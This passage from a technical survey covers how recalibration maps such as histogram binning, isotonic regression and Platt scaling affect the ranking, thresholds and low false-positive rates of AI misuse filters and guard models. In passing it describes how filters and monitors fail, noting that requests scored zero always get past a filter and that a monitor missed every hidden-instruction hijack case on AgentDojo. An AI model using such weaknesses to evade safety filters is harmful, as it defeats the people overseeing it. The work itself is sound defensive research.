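Fitting a separate curve for each language or type of harm preserves the order within each group but changes the overall ranking, and may improve it. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) examines 239 pairs of scoring methods in which one method had the higher AUROC on every task. In 66 of these pairs, the other method could have the higher AUROC on some mixture of the tasks, because scores from different tasks were not comparable. Replacing each score with its percentile within its own task removed all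 66 reversals.

### Isotonic regression makes ties

Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores, but it gives every item in a block the same probability. *Probability calibration*, in the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, therefore recommends Platt scaling to anyone who needs to keep the ranking strictly intact.

On the calibration set, the ties from isotonic regression do not lower the AUROC. The method merges neighbouring blocks only where the labels contradict the order of the scores, so each merger replaces a wrong order with a tie. In the earlier example with twelve items, this raises the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.83.

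Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023), in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression*, give a general proof that isotonic regression replaces the ROC curve with its convex hull, the lowest curve without dents that lies on or above it. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it is the AUROC. The area under the hull is at least as large, so the AUROC stays the same or rises.

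Isotonic regression also keeps a threshold that minimises expected cost, for any fixed costs of misses and false alarms. The expected cost is then a linear function of the two error rates, so one of the hull's corners always minimises it, and isotonic regression removes only thresholds between corners.

Kull and colleagues explain that the slope of the hull also gives the new probabilities. In the twelve-item example, the block from i to k contains two of the five misuse items and one of the seven benign ones, so its slope is (2/5)/(1/7) = 2.8. Multiplying the slope by the overall odds of misuse, 5 to 7, gives odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of 0.67.

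All this holds on the calibration set. New items that fall in the same block lose any correct order the raw scores gave them, so the number of blocks matters. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (Rossellini, Barber and colleagues, 2026) proves that n labelled examples can produce at most about 0.88 × n^(2/3) different probabilities, or about 410 for 10,000 examples.

The argument relies on counting fractions. Each block's probability is a fraction whose denominator can't exceed the number of items in the block, and few fractions have small denominators. The values 0 and 1 need one item each, 1/2 needs two, 1/3 and 2/3 need three each, and 1/4 and 3/4 need four each. These seven values already need 18 items.

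The same limit applies to histogram binning. Isotonic regression has a distribution-free bound on its ECE, but the bound shrinks only at a rate of about n^(−1/6).

On real data, isotonic regression usually returns far fewer distinct probabilities. Rossellini and colleagues cite earlier work in which the expected number grows only as n^(1/3) when the outcomes have Gaussian noise, and as log n when the score carries no information. Rare misuse also limits the number, because each block with a probability above zero must contain at least one misuse item. If the calibration set has 20 misuse items, isotonic regression can return at most 21 distinct probabilities, however many benign items there are.

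### How much histogram binning can cost

Histogram binning gives all items in a bin the same score, and it can also reverse the order of two bins. Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues prove that with B equal-mass bins and a large calibration set, the AUROC falls by at most 1/(2B), which is 0.05 for ten bins and 0.005 for a hundred.

The proof covers all pairs of one misuse item and one benign item, starting with pairs whose items are in different bins. Let θ_H be the true misuse rate in the higher-scoring bin and θ_L the rate in the lower-scoring bin. Since the bins are the same size, the number of pairs with the misuse item in the higher bin is proportional to θ_H(1 − θ_L), and the raw score ranks these pairs correctly. The number with the misuse item in the lower bin is proportional to θ_L(1 − θ_H), and the raw score ranks these incorrectly.

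If binning keeps the two bins in order, nothing changes for any of these pairs. If it reverses the bins, the correct pairs become incorrect and the incorrect ones become correct. The net loss is then proportional to

θ_H(1 − θ_L) − θ_L(1 − θ_H) = θ_H − θ_L.

With enough calibration data, binning reverses the bins only when θ_L is larger than θ_H, and the loss is then negative. So pairs in different bins never lower the AUROC, and they raise it wherever the classifier has whole bins in the wrong order. In one simulation by Pakdaman Naeini's group, binning raised the AUROC from 0.50, which is no better than chance, to 0.84.

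Any loss must therefore come from pairs within the same bin. Binning turns each of these into a tie, which counts as half, while the raw score earned at most 1 for it. The loss is therefore at most half the probability that a random misuse item and a random benign item share a bin. Bin k holds a fraction θ_k / Σθ of all misuse and (1 − θ_k) / Σ(1 − θ) of all benign items, so

loss ≤ ½ × Σ θ_k(1 − θ_k) / (Σ θ_k × Σ (1 − θ_k)).

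The last step uses Chebyshev's sum inequality. If one list of numbers rises while another falls, the average of their products is no greater than the product of their averages. Here, bins with a larger θ_k have a smaller 1 − θ_k, so

(1/B) Σ θ_k(1 − θ_k) ≤ (1/B) Σ θ_k × (1/B) Σ (1 − θ_k).

The fraction of misuse-benign pairs that share a bin is therefore at most 1/B, so the loss is at most half that, 1/(2B). Two items placed in bins at random would share one with probability 1/B. A misuse item and a benign item share one no more often than that, because bins with more of one kind have less of the other.

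The actual loss depends heavily on the base rate, and it is closest to the limit of 1/(2B) when misuse is rare and the classifier is good. Suppose half of all items are misuse and the classifier separates them perfectly from the benign ones. With ten bins, the top five contain only misuse and the bottom five only benign items, so nothing is lost because no misuse item shares a bin with a benign one. But when misuse is rare, benign items fill nearly every bin, and each misuse item shares its bin with about 1/B of them wherever it falls. If the classifier ranked those pairs correctly before binning, the loss is almost the full 1/(2B).

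### When the limit does not hold

The 1/(2B) limit holds only for equal-mass bins. With other bins, the AUROC loss can reach half the probability that a misuse item and a benign item share a bin. Suppose a guard model scores all misuse items and 30% of benign items above 0.9. Ten equal-width bins put all of these in the top bin, and the AUROC can fall by 0.15.

The proof also assumes that all bins have different estimated rates. Bins with the same estimate are tied, which is common when misuse is rare because many bins contain no misuse. At a base rate of 0.005, 61% of calibration sets with 100 examples contain no misuse at all. In that case, every bin returns 0 and the AUROC drops to 0.5, regardless of the number of bins.

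Finally, the calibration set must be large enough for the estimated rates to have the right order. If two neighbouring bins have 1,000 examples each and true misuse rates of 0.010 and 0.012, they contain 10 and 12 misuse items on average, but the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about 4.7. The estimates are reversed about 30% of the time and equal another 8% of the time. Reducing the chance of a reversal to 5% would take about 15,000 examples per bin.

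Reversals like this have little effect on the AUROC, because they are likely only when the true rates are close. With ten bins and a base rate of 1%, this reversal would lower the AUROC by 0.002. It matters more if the filter's threshold falls between the two estimates, since the filter would then block the safer bin and pass the riskier one. An operator can prevent reversals by merging neighbouring bins whose estimates are in the wrong order, as isotonic regression does, though this creates more ties. Scaling-binning, which fits a curve before binning its outputs, has no reversals when the curve is increasing, because its bin averages are then also in order.

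### Calibration against sharpness

Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, put the loss of ranking power and the noise in the bins' estimates on the same scale. They define the recalibration risk as the average squared gap between an item's new probability and the true misuse rate at its raw score, and prove that

recalibration risk = calibration risk + sharpness risk.

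For binning, the calibration risk is the average squared gap between a bin's estimate and its true rate. The sharpness risk is the average squared gap between the bin's true rate and the true rate at each raw score within it. Suppose half the items in a bin have scores with a true rate of 0.1 and the other half have scores with a true rate of 0.3. The bin's true rate is then 0.2. If the calibration set gives an estimate of 0.23, the calibration risk is 0.03² = 0.0009 and the sharpness risk is 0.1² = 0.01. Their sum is 0.0109, which matches the recalibration risk computed directly as the average of 0.13² and 0.07².

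The two parts always add up this way because the estimate's error is the same for every item in a bin and the differences between the items' rates and the bin's rate average to zero, so the cross term disappears when the square is expanded. A one-to-one map such as Platt scaling has no sharpness risk, since it keeps different scores apart. All of its risk comes from having the wrong curve.

Sun and colleagues then bound both parts for equal-mass binning. The calibration risk is at most roughly B/n, ignoring a logarithmic factor, which follows from Gupta and Ramdas's bound on the worst bin. The bound on the sharpness risk assumes that the true misuse rate never falls as the score rises, and that between any two scores it rises by at most K times the share of traffic between them. Each bin holds about 1/B of the traffic, so the rate varies by at most about K/B within a bin, and the sharpness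 risk is at most 8K²/B². Without the second assumption, the bound is only 2/B.

The best number of bins balances a term that grows with B against one that shrinks as 1/B². Suppose the classifier is already calibrated and its scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The true rate then varies by 1/B within each bin, so the sharpness risk is 1/(12B²). The calibration risk is about B/(6n), because the variance of a label averages 1/6 over all the scores. The total,

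B/(6n) + 1/(12B²),

is smallest when its derivative, 1/(6n) − 1/(6B³), is zero. That happens when B³ = n, so the best number of bins is the cube root of the sample size: 10 bins for 1,000 examples and 100 for a million. With other classifiers, the cube root is multiplied by some constant. Eight times as much data justifies twice as many bins, and the recalibration risk falls to a quarter.

Sun and colleagues checked this on simulated data where they knew the true rates, using calibration sets of 100 to 10 million examples. The best number of bins grew as the cube root of the sample size, as predicted. The risk changed little near its minimum, so an operator doesn't need to find the exact best number. Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues had also recommended the cube root, based on older results about histogram classifiers.

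Scaling-binning can use many more bins. Sun and colleagues calculate that the number of bins can grow in proportion to n if the correct curve belongs to the family being fitted, which makes the sharpness risk very small.

The cube-root rule has a drawback for misuse filters because it minimises the average error over all traffic, and so gives little weight to the few high-scoring items they act on. If the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 0.01, the same calculation gives only about three bins for 10,000 examples, compared with about 22 in the earlier case. These rates differ so little in absolute terms that merging them adds hardly any squared error, even though some items are many times as likely as others to be misuse.

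### Ten bins and rare misuse

As a larger example, suppose a filter receives 100,000 requests, of which 500 are misuse, and its operator uses ten equal-mass bins of 10,000 requests. The classifier puts 495 of the misuse requests in the top bin and the other five in the next one. In the top bin, the average misuse request scores higher than 98% of the benign requests there, while the five in the next bin are spread evenly through it. The raw AUROC is 0.997.

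After binning, a misuse request in the top bin ranks above the 89,995 benign requests in the lower bins and ties with the 9,505 in its own, so it contributes (89,995 + 9,505/2) / 99,500 = 0.952 to the AUROC average. A misuse request in the next bin contributes 0.854. The AUROC is the average over all 500 misuse requests, which is 0.951, so the loss is within the limit of 0.05.

The AUROC is still high at 0.951, but the filter no longer has any strict thresholds. Every request in the top bin has the same probability, 0.0495, so the operator must block the whole bin or nothing. Blocking it stops 10,000 requests, 9,505 of them benign, for a false-positive rate of 9.6%.

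The raw score allows much better thresholds. On average, 190 benign requests score above each misuse request in the top bin. At most 19% of these misuse requests can have 995 or more benign requests above them, because otherwise the average would exceed 190. So at a threshold that blocks 995 benign requests, a false-positive rate of 1%, the raw score catches at least 400 of the 500 misuse requests.

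| Rule | Benign requests blocked | Misuse requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score, threshold at 1% false positives | 995 | at least 400 |
| Ten bins, block the whole top bin | 9,505 | 495 |
| Ten bins, block a random tenth of the top bin | about 950 | about 50 |

The AUROC falls so little because it counts a tie as half, which amounts to assuming that the filter breaks ties at random (last row). A filter that broke ties at random could reach a false-positive rate of 1%, but it would catch only about a tenth of the misuse.

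Perfect calibration does not solve the problem. If a miss counts 20 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is again 1/21, or 0.048. The top bin is just above this, so the filter blocks all of it. With each false alarm counting as 1, the filter's 9,505 false alarms and five misses total 9,605. The threshold on the raw score would give a total of at most 995 + 100 × 20 = 2,995.

A better classifier would not help much either. Even if every misuse request ranked above every benign one, the top bin would still contain 9,500 benign requests. In general, if the base rate π is smaller than 1/B, the lowest false-positive rate at which the filter can block anything is at least

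(1/B − π) / (1 − π).

The cube-root rule would suggest about 46 bins for 100,000 examples, which brings this down only to 1.7%.

### Why low false-positive rates matter

Nearly all traffic is benign, so even a small false-positive rate affects many people. A rate of 1% means 10,000 wrongly blocked requests for every million benign ones. The chance of a false alarm also grows over a conversation or a long task. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a harmless ten-step task has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if each step independently has a 5% chance.

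Ordinary AUROC gives very little weight to the thresholds that such filters need. False-positive rates below 1% make up a hundredth of the ROC curve's horizontal axis, so a classifier could detect nothing in that range and still have an AUROC of 0.99.

Detectors with a high AUROC can still miss many unsafe cases when the threshold is set to keep false alarms low. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) tested detectors that read a language model's internal activations. All the trained detectors had an AUROC above 0.96, but their detection rates at 1% false positives differed by up to 0.34 between models. Gao tested a similar monitor on AgentDojo, a benchmark that uses hidden instructions to try to hijack an AI agent. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts. With ten attempts per case and a threshold chosen to raise false alarms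 in 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

One could instead report the detection rate at a single low false-positive rate, but this number is noisy. With 1,000 benign test items, for example, a false-positive rate of 0.1% depends on the score of a single item. Researchers at Anthropic therefore use a log-space AUROC. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, plot the detection rate against the logarithm of the false-positive rate, from 0.1% to 10%, and measure the area under that curve. If D(f) is the detection rate at a false-positive rate of f, and a perfect classifier is to score 1, the formula is

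log-space AUROC = ½ ∫ D(10^u) du, with u running from −3 to −1.

The range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the same measure over the same range.

In the example with ten bins, the raw score has a log-space AUROC of at least 0.64. After binning, the filter detects nothing at any false-positive rate below 9.6%, so its log-space AUROC is about 0.01. (Breaking ties at random would raise it to 0.22.) The ordinary AUROC fell only from 0.997 to 0.951, so an operator can judge the effect of binning better from the log-space measure or from a list of the false-positive rates that are still available. For a filter whose false-positive rate must stay below 0.1%, the range of rates that the log-space measure covers would need to start lower.

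### Keeping the strict thresholds

One remedy is to use narrow bins at the top of the range, where the filter acts. Increasing the number of equal-mass bins instead takes many labels. In the example, even a perfect classifier would need 167 of them to allow a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Under Gupta and Ramdas's bound, guaranteeing with 95% probability that every bin's error stays below 0.05 would then take nearly 300,000 labels.

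Four unequal bins are enough if they hold the top 0.1% of traffic, the next 0.9%, the next 9% and the remaining 90%. The operator can set these edges using unlabelled scores. For the same error and confidence as above, each bin needs about 1,015 labels, or about 4,060 in total. Getting that many from the top bin by labelling random traffic would take about a million labels. The operator can avoid this by scoring a little over a million requests without labelling them, then labelling a random sample from each bin. The lowest bin will need more labels if its exact rate matters.

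Isotonic regression automatically uses narrower bins where the misuse rate rises quickly, but its top bin may contain very few examples, as it did with the twelve items.

The other main remedy is to keep both numbers, using the raw score to rank and block items and the bin's value as the probability. Ranking by the raw score needs no labels. Choosing a threshold with a guaranteed false-positive rate does, but only benign ones. The simplest rule is to take the highest score among m benign calibration examples and block only items that score strictly higher. If the false-positive rate at some threshold is α, the chance that all m examples fall at or below it is (1 − α)^m. Requiring this to be no more than δ gives the formula that Gao uses:

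m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

With δ = 0.05, this means 59 benign examples for a false-positive rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. A larger set allows a lower threshold. With 10,000 benign examples, the operator can use the fifth-highest score instead of the highest and still guarantee 0.1%. The examples must be independent and come from the same distribution as the benign traffic. The operator can use the benign examples from a random calibration set already collected for the bins.

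The condition "strictly higher" keeps the false-positive guarantee valid when scores tie. If a guard model gives many benign requests a score of exactly 1, blocking everything at or above 1 could block far too many of them. Under Gao's rule the filter would block nothing, because no score is above 1. The guarantee therefore doesn't ensure a useful detection rate, but the empty result at least shows that the scores are too coarse for the target.

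When the threshold lies inside a bin, the bin's probability no longer gives the share of blocked requests that are misuse. In the example, the top bin has a probability of 0.0495, but at least 400 of the roughly 1,400 requests above the raw threshold are misuse, or about 29%. An operator who needs that share has to estimate it separately. Labelling about 740 randomly chosen blocked requests would estimate it to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

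One can also combine the two numbers into a single number by merging any reversed bins and then drawing straight lines between the bin values. The result is strictly increasing and needs no extra labels. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* tests this kind of interpolation on percentile maps, and it preserved all 140 AUROCs exactly. The stepped version changed them by at most 0.0005. The change was this small because that version had a step for each distinct calibration score instead of ten wide bins. However, the interpolated map is one-to-one, so it loses binning's distribution-free guarantee.

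## Experiments on ordinary data: calibration gained and ranking lost

Most head-to-head tests of recalibration maps use data from outside AI safety. One of the oldest uses records from the charity that paid 68 cents per letter. The dataset, called KDD-98 after a 1998 data-mining contest, covers 95,412 past donors for fitting and 96,367 for testing. About 5% of them donated in response to the letter.

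### The charity's letters

Zadrozny and Elkan trained a naive Bayes classifier on seven attributes of each donor and recalibrated it with ten equal-mass bins. They then calculated the profit from mailing only people whose expected gift exceeded 68 cents. The Brier scores below are half the published figures because those count the error for both classes.

| Probability of a gift | Brier score on test data | Profit on test data |
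|---|---|---|
| Raw naive Bayes | 0.0506 | $9,531 |
| Binned naive Bayes | 0.0476 | $14,642 |
| Base rate for everyone | 0.0480 | $12,252 |

Writing to everyone would have earned $10,560, so using the raw probabilities was worse than not selecting people. Binning added more than $5,000, even though its Brier score is only slightly better than that of a constant prediction. The Brier score averages over all 96,367 people, while the profit depends on whose predicted probabilities fall on the right side of their own thresholds. On a second dataset, from the CoIL challenge, about 6% of examples were positive. Binned naive Bayes had the best Brier score of any method there, at 0.0537, compared with 0.0670 for the raw scores and 0.0560 for always predicting the base rate.

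The loss of ranking was visible in the lift, the share of donors in a selected group divided by their share in the whole population. Raw and binned scores had the same lift when the charity selected the top tenth, the top two tenths and so on. For any group smaller than a tenth, the lift of the binned scores stayed roughly flat, because everyone in the top bin had the same probability. A charity with money for only 2,000 letters would have had to pick names from that bin at random.

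Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues tested three classifiers with five recalibration maps on the same data. One of the classifiers was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which scores items by their distance from a straight boundary. The table omits two maps of their own, which estimate how the scores of each class are distributed.

| Classifier and measure | Raw | Histogram binning | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
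|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ECE | 0.449 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Logistic regression, AUROC | 0.613 | 0.610 | 0.613 | 0.612 |
| Naive Bayes, ECE | 0.390 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.023 |
| Naive Bayes, AUROC | 0.603 | 0.600 | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Linear SVM, ECE | 0.660 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.091 |
| Linear SVM, AUROC | 0.615 | 0.614 | 0.615 | 0.500 |

Binning removed nearly all of the calibration error and lowered AUROC by at most 0.003. Both results make binning look more effective than it was. The raw logistic regression had an ECE of 0.449 and a root-mean-square error of 0.500, exactly what a model that predicted 0.5 for everyone would have on these data. Replacing its output with the base rate would also have removed almost all of the calibration error. After recalibration the root-mean-square error was 0.218, compared with 0.219 for the base rate alone.

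The AUROC loss was small partly because these classifiers ranked items poorly to begin with. If positives are rare and their rate rises linearly with an item's rank, grouping items into B equal-mass bins lowers AUROC by (AUROC − 0.5)/B². With ten bins and an AUROC of 0.613, the loss is about 0.001. A classifier that ranks rare positives almost perfectly would lose nearly 0.05 with the same number of bins.

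The fall from 0.615 to 0.500 under isotonic regression is harder to explain, and Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues do not comment on it. A constant prediction gives an AUROC of 0.5, but a constant at the base rate would have an ECE near zero, not 0.091. With 95,412 examples, a non-decreasing step function should keep nearly all of the ranking, as it did for the other two classifiers. A software or numerical fault is a more likely cause than a weakness of the method, so this figure is poor evidence of how much isotonic regression harms ranking.

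Both groups fitted their maps on the examples they had used to train the classifiers. Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues noticed no overfitting, which is plausible for simple models that cannot memorise 95,000 people. More flexible models can memorise their training data. Zadrozny and Elkan also averaged the predictions of 100 decision trees, which would have earned $48,639 on the training data but earned only $10,190 on the test data. A map fitted to the training scores of such a model would greatly overstate how reliable its high scores are on new items.

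### A score in the wrong order

Binning can also raise the AUROC if the classifier has whole ranges of scores in the wrong order. Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues simulated two classes that no straight line could separate, with 1,000 points for training and calibration and 1,000 for testing. A linear SVM had an AUROC of 0.50 on this data. Binning raised this to 0.84 and isotonic regression to 0.65, while Platt scaling left it at 0.50. The ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.07 with binning, stayed at 0.28 with Platt scaling and rose to 0.35 with isotonic regression.

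A smaller example shows why the three maps differ. Suppose 30 items are split by score into three bins of ten, containing one, nine and one positives. Items in the middle bin are the most likely to be positive, and ranking the bins by raw score gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

- Histogram binning returns 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. This moves the middle bin to the top, and the AUROC becomes 0.88.
- Isotonic regression may not go down as the score rises, so it merges the second and third bins at 0.5. The AUROC becomes 0.69.
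- Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps the order of the bins, so the AUROC stays at 0.5.

A better classifier, an SVM with a curved boundary, reached an AUROC of 1.00 on the same simulated data before any recalibration, so its ranking needed no repair. Binning reduced its ECE from 0.14 to 0.01, but after Platt scaling the ECE was 0.15. If binning substantially raises the AUROC of a misuse classifier, its operator should therefore find the range of scores that is out of order and check what kind of request falls there.

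### How many labels the maps need

In a separate simulation, Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues varied the size of the calibration set for the linear SVM. The ECE after binning was 0.14 with 100 examples, 0.05 with 1,000, 0.03 with 10,000 and 0.01 with a million. Even a perfectly calibrated map would have an ECE of about 0.01 on their 10,000 test items by chance. They concluded that about 1,000 examples are enough, but the resulting average error of 0.05 would be far too large when misuse is rare.

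Gupta and Ramdas measured how much splitting the calibration set worsens calibration, using records of 30,000 credit-card customers. They trained a logistic regression on 10,000 customers to predict default and applied Platt scaling with another 5,000. From the remaining 15,000 they drew a calibration set and a test set of 5,000, and repeated the draw 100 times. With 1,000 calibration examples and ten bins, 79% of test customers received a probability within 0.05 of the default rate observed in their bin. This fell to 63% when the calibration set was split and half of the examples were used to set the bin edges.

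The smaller number of labels explains almost all of the difference. Splitting leaves 50 labels per bin instead of 100. For a bin with a true rate of 0.2, the normal approximation gives a 79% chance with 100 labels, and a 62% chance with 50, that the estimate is within 0.05 of the true rate.

Isotonic regression and equal-width bins did well in this test when Gupta and Ramdas averaged the error over customers, but badly when they measured the error in the worst bin. Both methods produce some bins with very few examples, and those bins had the largest errors. Scaling-binning, which averages a fitted curve's outputs instead of the labels, was nearly the best method with 1,000 examples. With 7,000, plain equal-mass binning beat it, presumably because averaging more labels reduced the noise, while any error in the fitted curve remained.

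Gupta and Ramdas suggest 5, 10 and 22 bins for calibration sets of 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 examples, where the cube-root rule would give 10, 17 and 27. They chose fewer bins to limit the error in the worst bin, while the cube-root rule minimises average error.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, tested much smaller sets on Laya, a text model that picks one of several listed answers. They grouped 1,065 questions by type and number of options, then calibrated the model's confidence in its chosen answer separately for each group. Temperature scaling came close to its lowest error with ten labelled items per group. Platt scaling needed about 20 to reach a similar error, histogram binning 40 and isotonic regression 80. With 320 items per group, Platt scaling had the lowest error.

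The same test shows that a single calibration map can fail on mixed data. Laya was overconfident by 0.22 on questions with eleven or more options and underconfident by 0.05 on those with three to five. These errors partly cancelled, so the overall ECE was only 0.073. Using one temperature for all questions raised it to 0.173, because the groups needed opposite corrections. Using a separate temperature for each group cut the average of the groups' ECEs from 0.143 to 0.073. A misuse classifier that covers several languages or types of harm could have the same problem. The exact numbers may not carry over, since a language model wrote and labelled all the questions.

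### Comparisons across many datasets

Two large comparisons from 2026 test whether such results hold across datasets. In January, Manokhin and Grønhaug applied five recalibration methods to 21 classifiers on 30 binary tabular datasets. The methods did not include histogram binning, but they did include Venn-Abers calibration, a form of Venn calibration that uses isotonic regression. Venn-Abers computes two probabilities for a new item, p₀ when the item is treated as negative and p₁ when it is treated as positive, and combines them into a final probability of p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁).

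| Method | Average change in log-loss | Cases where log-loss improved | Average change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venn-Abers | −14.2% | 63% | −4.1% |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67% | −3.9% |
| Platt scaling | −9.8% | 50% | an improvement |
| Isotonic regression | a slight rise | not stated | −3.7% |

Platt scaling made log-loss worse about as often as it made it better, which the averages obscure. The largest gains came from classifiers whose original probabilities were poor. Recalibration usually helped linear discriminant analysis, a simple linear method, but usually hurt CatBoost, a strong method based on decision trees. TabICL, a pretrained network for tables and the best classifier in the study, also did better without recalibration. Recalibrating a classifier that is already well calibrated can therefore make it worse, so operators should compare results with and without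 recalibration on held-out data.

Discrimination barely changed. The average AUROC rose by 0.06% with beta calibration and fell by less than 1% with each of the other methods, although every method lowered it more often than it raised it. Some of the change came from the classifiers rather than the calibration maps, because Manokhin and Grønhaug took the calibration set out of the training data, leaving the recalibrated classifiers with less to train on. Platt scaling with a positive slope cannot change the AUROC, so any change there must come from the underlying classifier. The study did not test whether these small differences were statistically significant.

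*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, May 2026) is a larger comparison that does include histogram binning. Of its nearly 2,000 experiments, 1,159 have two classes (1,146 on tabular data and 13 on images). Each experiment recalibrates a trained classifier's stored predictions, so the classifier itself doesn't change. The main measure is the change in Brier score. A recalibration map can lower this score only by improving calibration, and any ranking information it destroys raises the score.

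Histogram binning did well on ECE but badly on the Brier score. In the largest group, 832 experiments with older classifiers, binning methods did worse on average than no recalibration. The best methods were smooth curves: beta calibration, Platt scaling on the logit, and quadratic scaling, which adds a squared term to the logistic curve. Isotonic regression improved when Berta and colleagues replaced its steps with sloping lines. They warn against ranking methods by ECE, because binned ECE favours calibration maps that use bins and ignores lost sharpness.

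The benefit of recalibration depended on the classifiers. Berta and colleagues score each method by the share of rival methods it beats, averaged over experiments. Leaving the scores unchanged beat about half of the alternatives for the older tabular classifiers, but fewer than 20% for the image classifiers. The best method beat only about 60% of its rivals for the tabular classifiers and more than 80% for the image classifiers. These shares show how often a method wins, not by how much. The comparison also used fixed settings, and binning might do better if the number of bins were chosen for each dataset.

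The weak results of Platt scaling in January may come from fitting the curve to probabilities instead of logits. When Berta and colleagues tested both versions, Platt scaling on probabilities did worse than no recalibration on the older tabular classifiers, while the version on logits was among the three best methods overall.

### Probabilities of exactly 0 and 1

Isotonic regression lowered the average Brier score in the January study but raised the average log-loss. Log-loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does, and isotonic regression can make the most confident mistakes possible because it can assign probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. It gives every new item in the lowest block of its step function a probability of 0 if that block contains only benign calibration examples, and every new item in the highest block a probability of 1 if that block contains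 only misuse.

In *Beyond ECE*, Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026) measured how often this happens on 15 datasets, ten of them with two classes. They trained XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, and fitted the maps on held-out data. In their measure, a wrong answer with confidence c counts as 1/(1 − c), so an error at 0.5 counts as 2 and one at 0.999 as 1,000. The total, divided by the number of items, should be about 1 if the confidences are calibrated. They call the confidences on a dataset risky if the result is more than one standard deviation above 1.

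By this test, the raw scores were risky on 6 of the 15 datasets, isotonic regression on 11 and Platt scaling on 3. In simulations, perfectly calibrated confidences were classed as risky about 10% of the time, so one or two of the 15 would be expected by chance. With the threshold at three standard deviations, the counts were 2 for the raw scores, 10 for isotonic regression and 0 for Platt scaling. The number of datasets is a more useful result than the size of the excess, which depends on where one caps the confidence, because an error at a confidence of exactly 1 would count as infinite.

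A safety filter would pass any item given a probability of 0, even if a miss were a million times as bad as a false alarm. The blocking threshold, C_alarm / (C_alarm + C_miss), shrinks as misses become worse relative to false alarms but never reaches 0. The filter would not send the item to a reviewer either, and the item would add nothing to an estimate of how much misuse there is. If the filter multiplies the odds from two classifiers, a zero from one makes the combined odds zero, whatever finite odds the other gives. Attackers who got their requests into the bottom block would always get past the filter.

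The data never justify a zero. A block with 1,000 benign examples and no misuse is still compatible with a true rate of 0.003. Smoothing takes account of this by adding imaginary examples to each block. Laplace's correction adds one positive and one negative, so k positives among n examples give (k + 1)/(n + 2). Zadrozny and Elkan object that this pulls every estimate towards 1/2, which is wrong when positives are rare. They add m imaginary examples at the base rate b instead:

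(k + b·m) / (n + m).

They recommend choosing m so that b·m is about 10, which gave m = 200 for the charity data. Smoothing there narrowed the range of a decision tree's scores from 0–1 to 0.022–0.102. They found that the exact value of m made little difference, but it can matter a lot when misuse is rare, as the table shows for a base rate of 0.005.

| Misuse in the block | No smoothing | Laplace | Base rate, m = 2,000 | Base rate, m = 20 |
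|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 1,000 | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0 of 10 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.0050 | 0.0033 |
| 50 of 50 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.029 | 0.72 |

The recommended rule gives m = 2,000 here, which lowers the estimated probability of misuse to 0.029 for a block that contained only misuse. If a miss is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.048, so the filter would pass everything in that block. A much smaller m avoids this and still removes the estimates of zero. Laplace's correction works well for large blocks, but with it the filter would reject everything in a block of ten harmless examples.

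Smoothing can also undo the ordering that isotonic regression guarantees. With Laplace's correction, a bottom block with no misuse among 10 examples gets 0.083, while a higher block with one among 100 gets 0.020. Raising every probability below a small floor to that floor avoids such reversals, and so does making all blocks the same size. Venn-Abers calibration has smoothing built in. For an item that scores below every calibration example, with a bottom block of n benign examples, p₀ is 0 and p₁ is 1/(n + 1). The formula then gives 1/(n + 2), the same as Laplace's correction. This smoothing may be why Venn-Abers had the best average log-loss in January, although it is built from isotonic regression.

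### How misuse data differ

Positives were much more common in these experiments than misuse is in most traffic. Even the charity's training data contained 4,843 donors. If one request in a thousand were misuse, an operator would need to label about 4.8 million random requests to find that many cases. Nearly all the data are also tables or images, and Berta and colleagues list language models among the areas still to be tested.

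The comparisons are also limited in how they measure ranking. They report the AUROC or the Brier score, but not the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1% or 0.1%. One cannot tell from a change of 0.003 in AUROC whether a calibration map has removed the strict thresholds a filter needs. The only direct sign of that loss is the flat stretch in Zadrozny and Elkan's lift chart.

The test data also resembled the calibration data, usually because the researchers had split one dataset at random. Manokhin and Grønhaug deliberately excluded data that change over time. Martin-Maroto and colleagues warn that their risk measure can mislead once a model is in use, because the data distribution may have shifted.

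## Measurements of guard models before and after recalibration

Researchers have measured the calibration of more than twenty guard models since 2024, and most were badly calibrated on at least some benchmarks. They have tested recalibration less often, mostly with temperature scaling. The closest test of histogram binning uses hate-speech classifiers.

### Why the scores crowd near 0 and 1

A guard model's misuse score depends on the difference between its logits for the two verdict words. Fine-tuning usually minimises the log-loss on the correct word. Increasing the difference in favour of that word from 4 to 8 reduces the loss from 0.018 to 0.0003, so training keeps widening the difference even after the model classifies an example correctly, and the score moves closer to 0 or 1. Even borderline requests are labelled "safe" or "unsafe" in the training data, rather than given an intermediate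 value such as 0.7.

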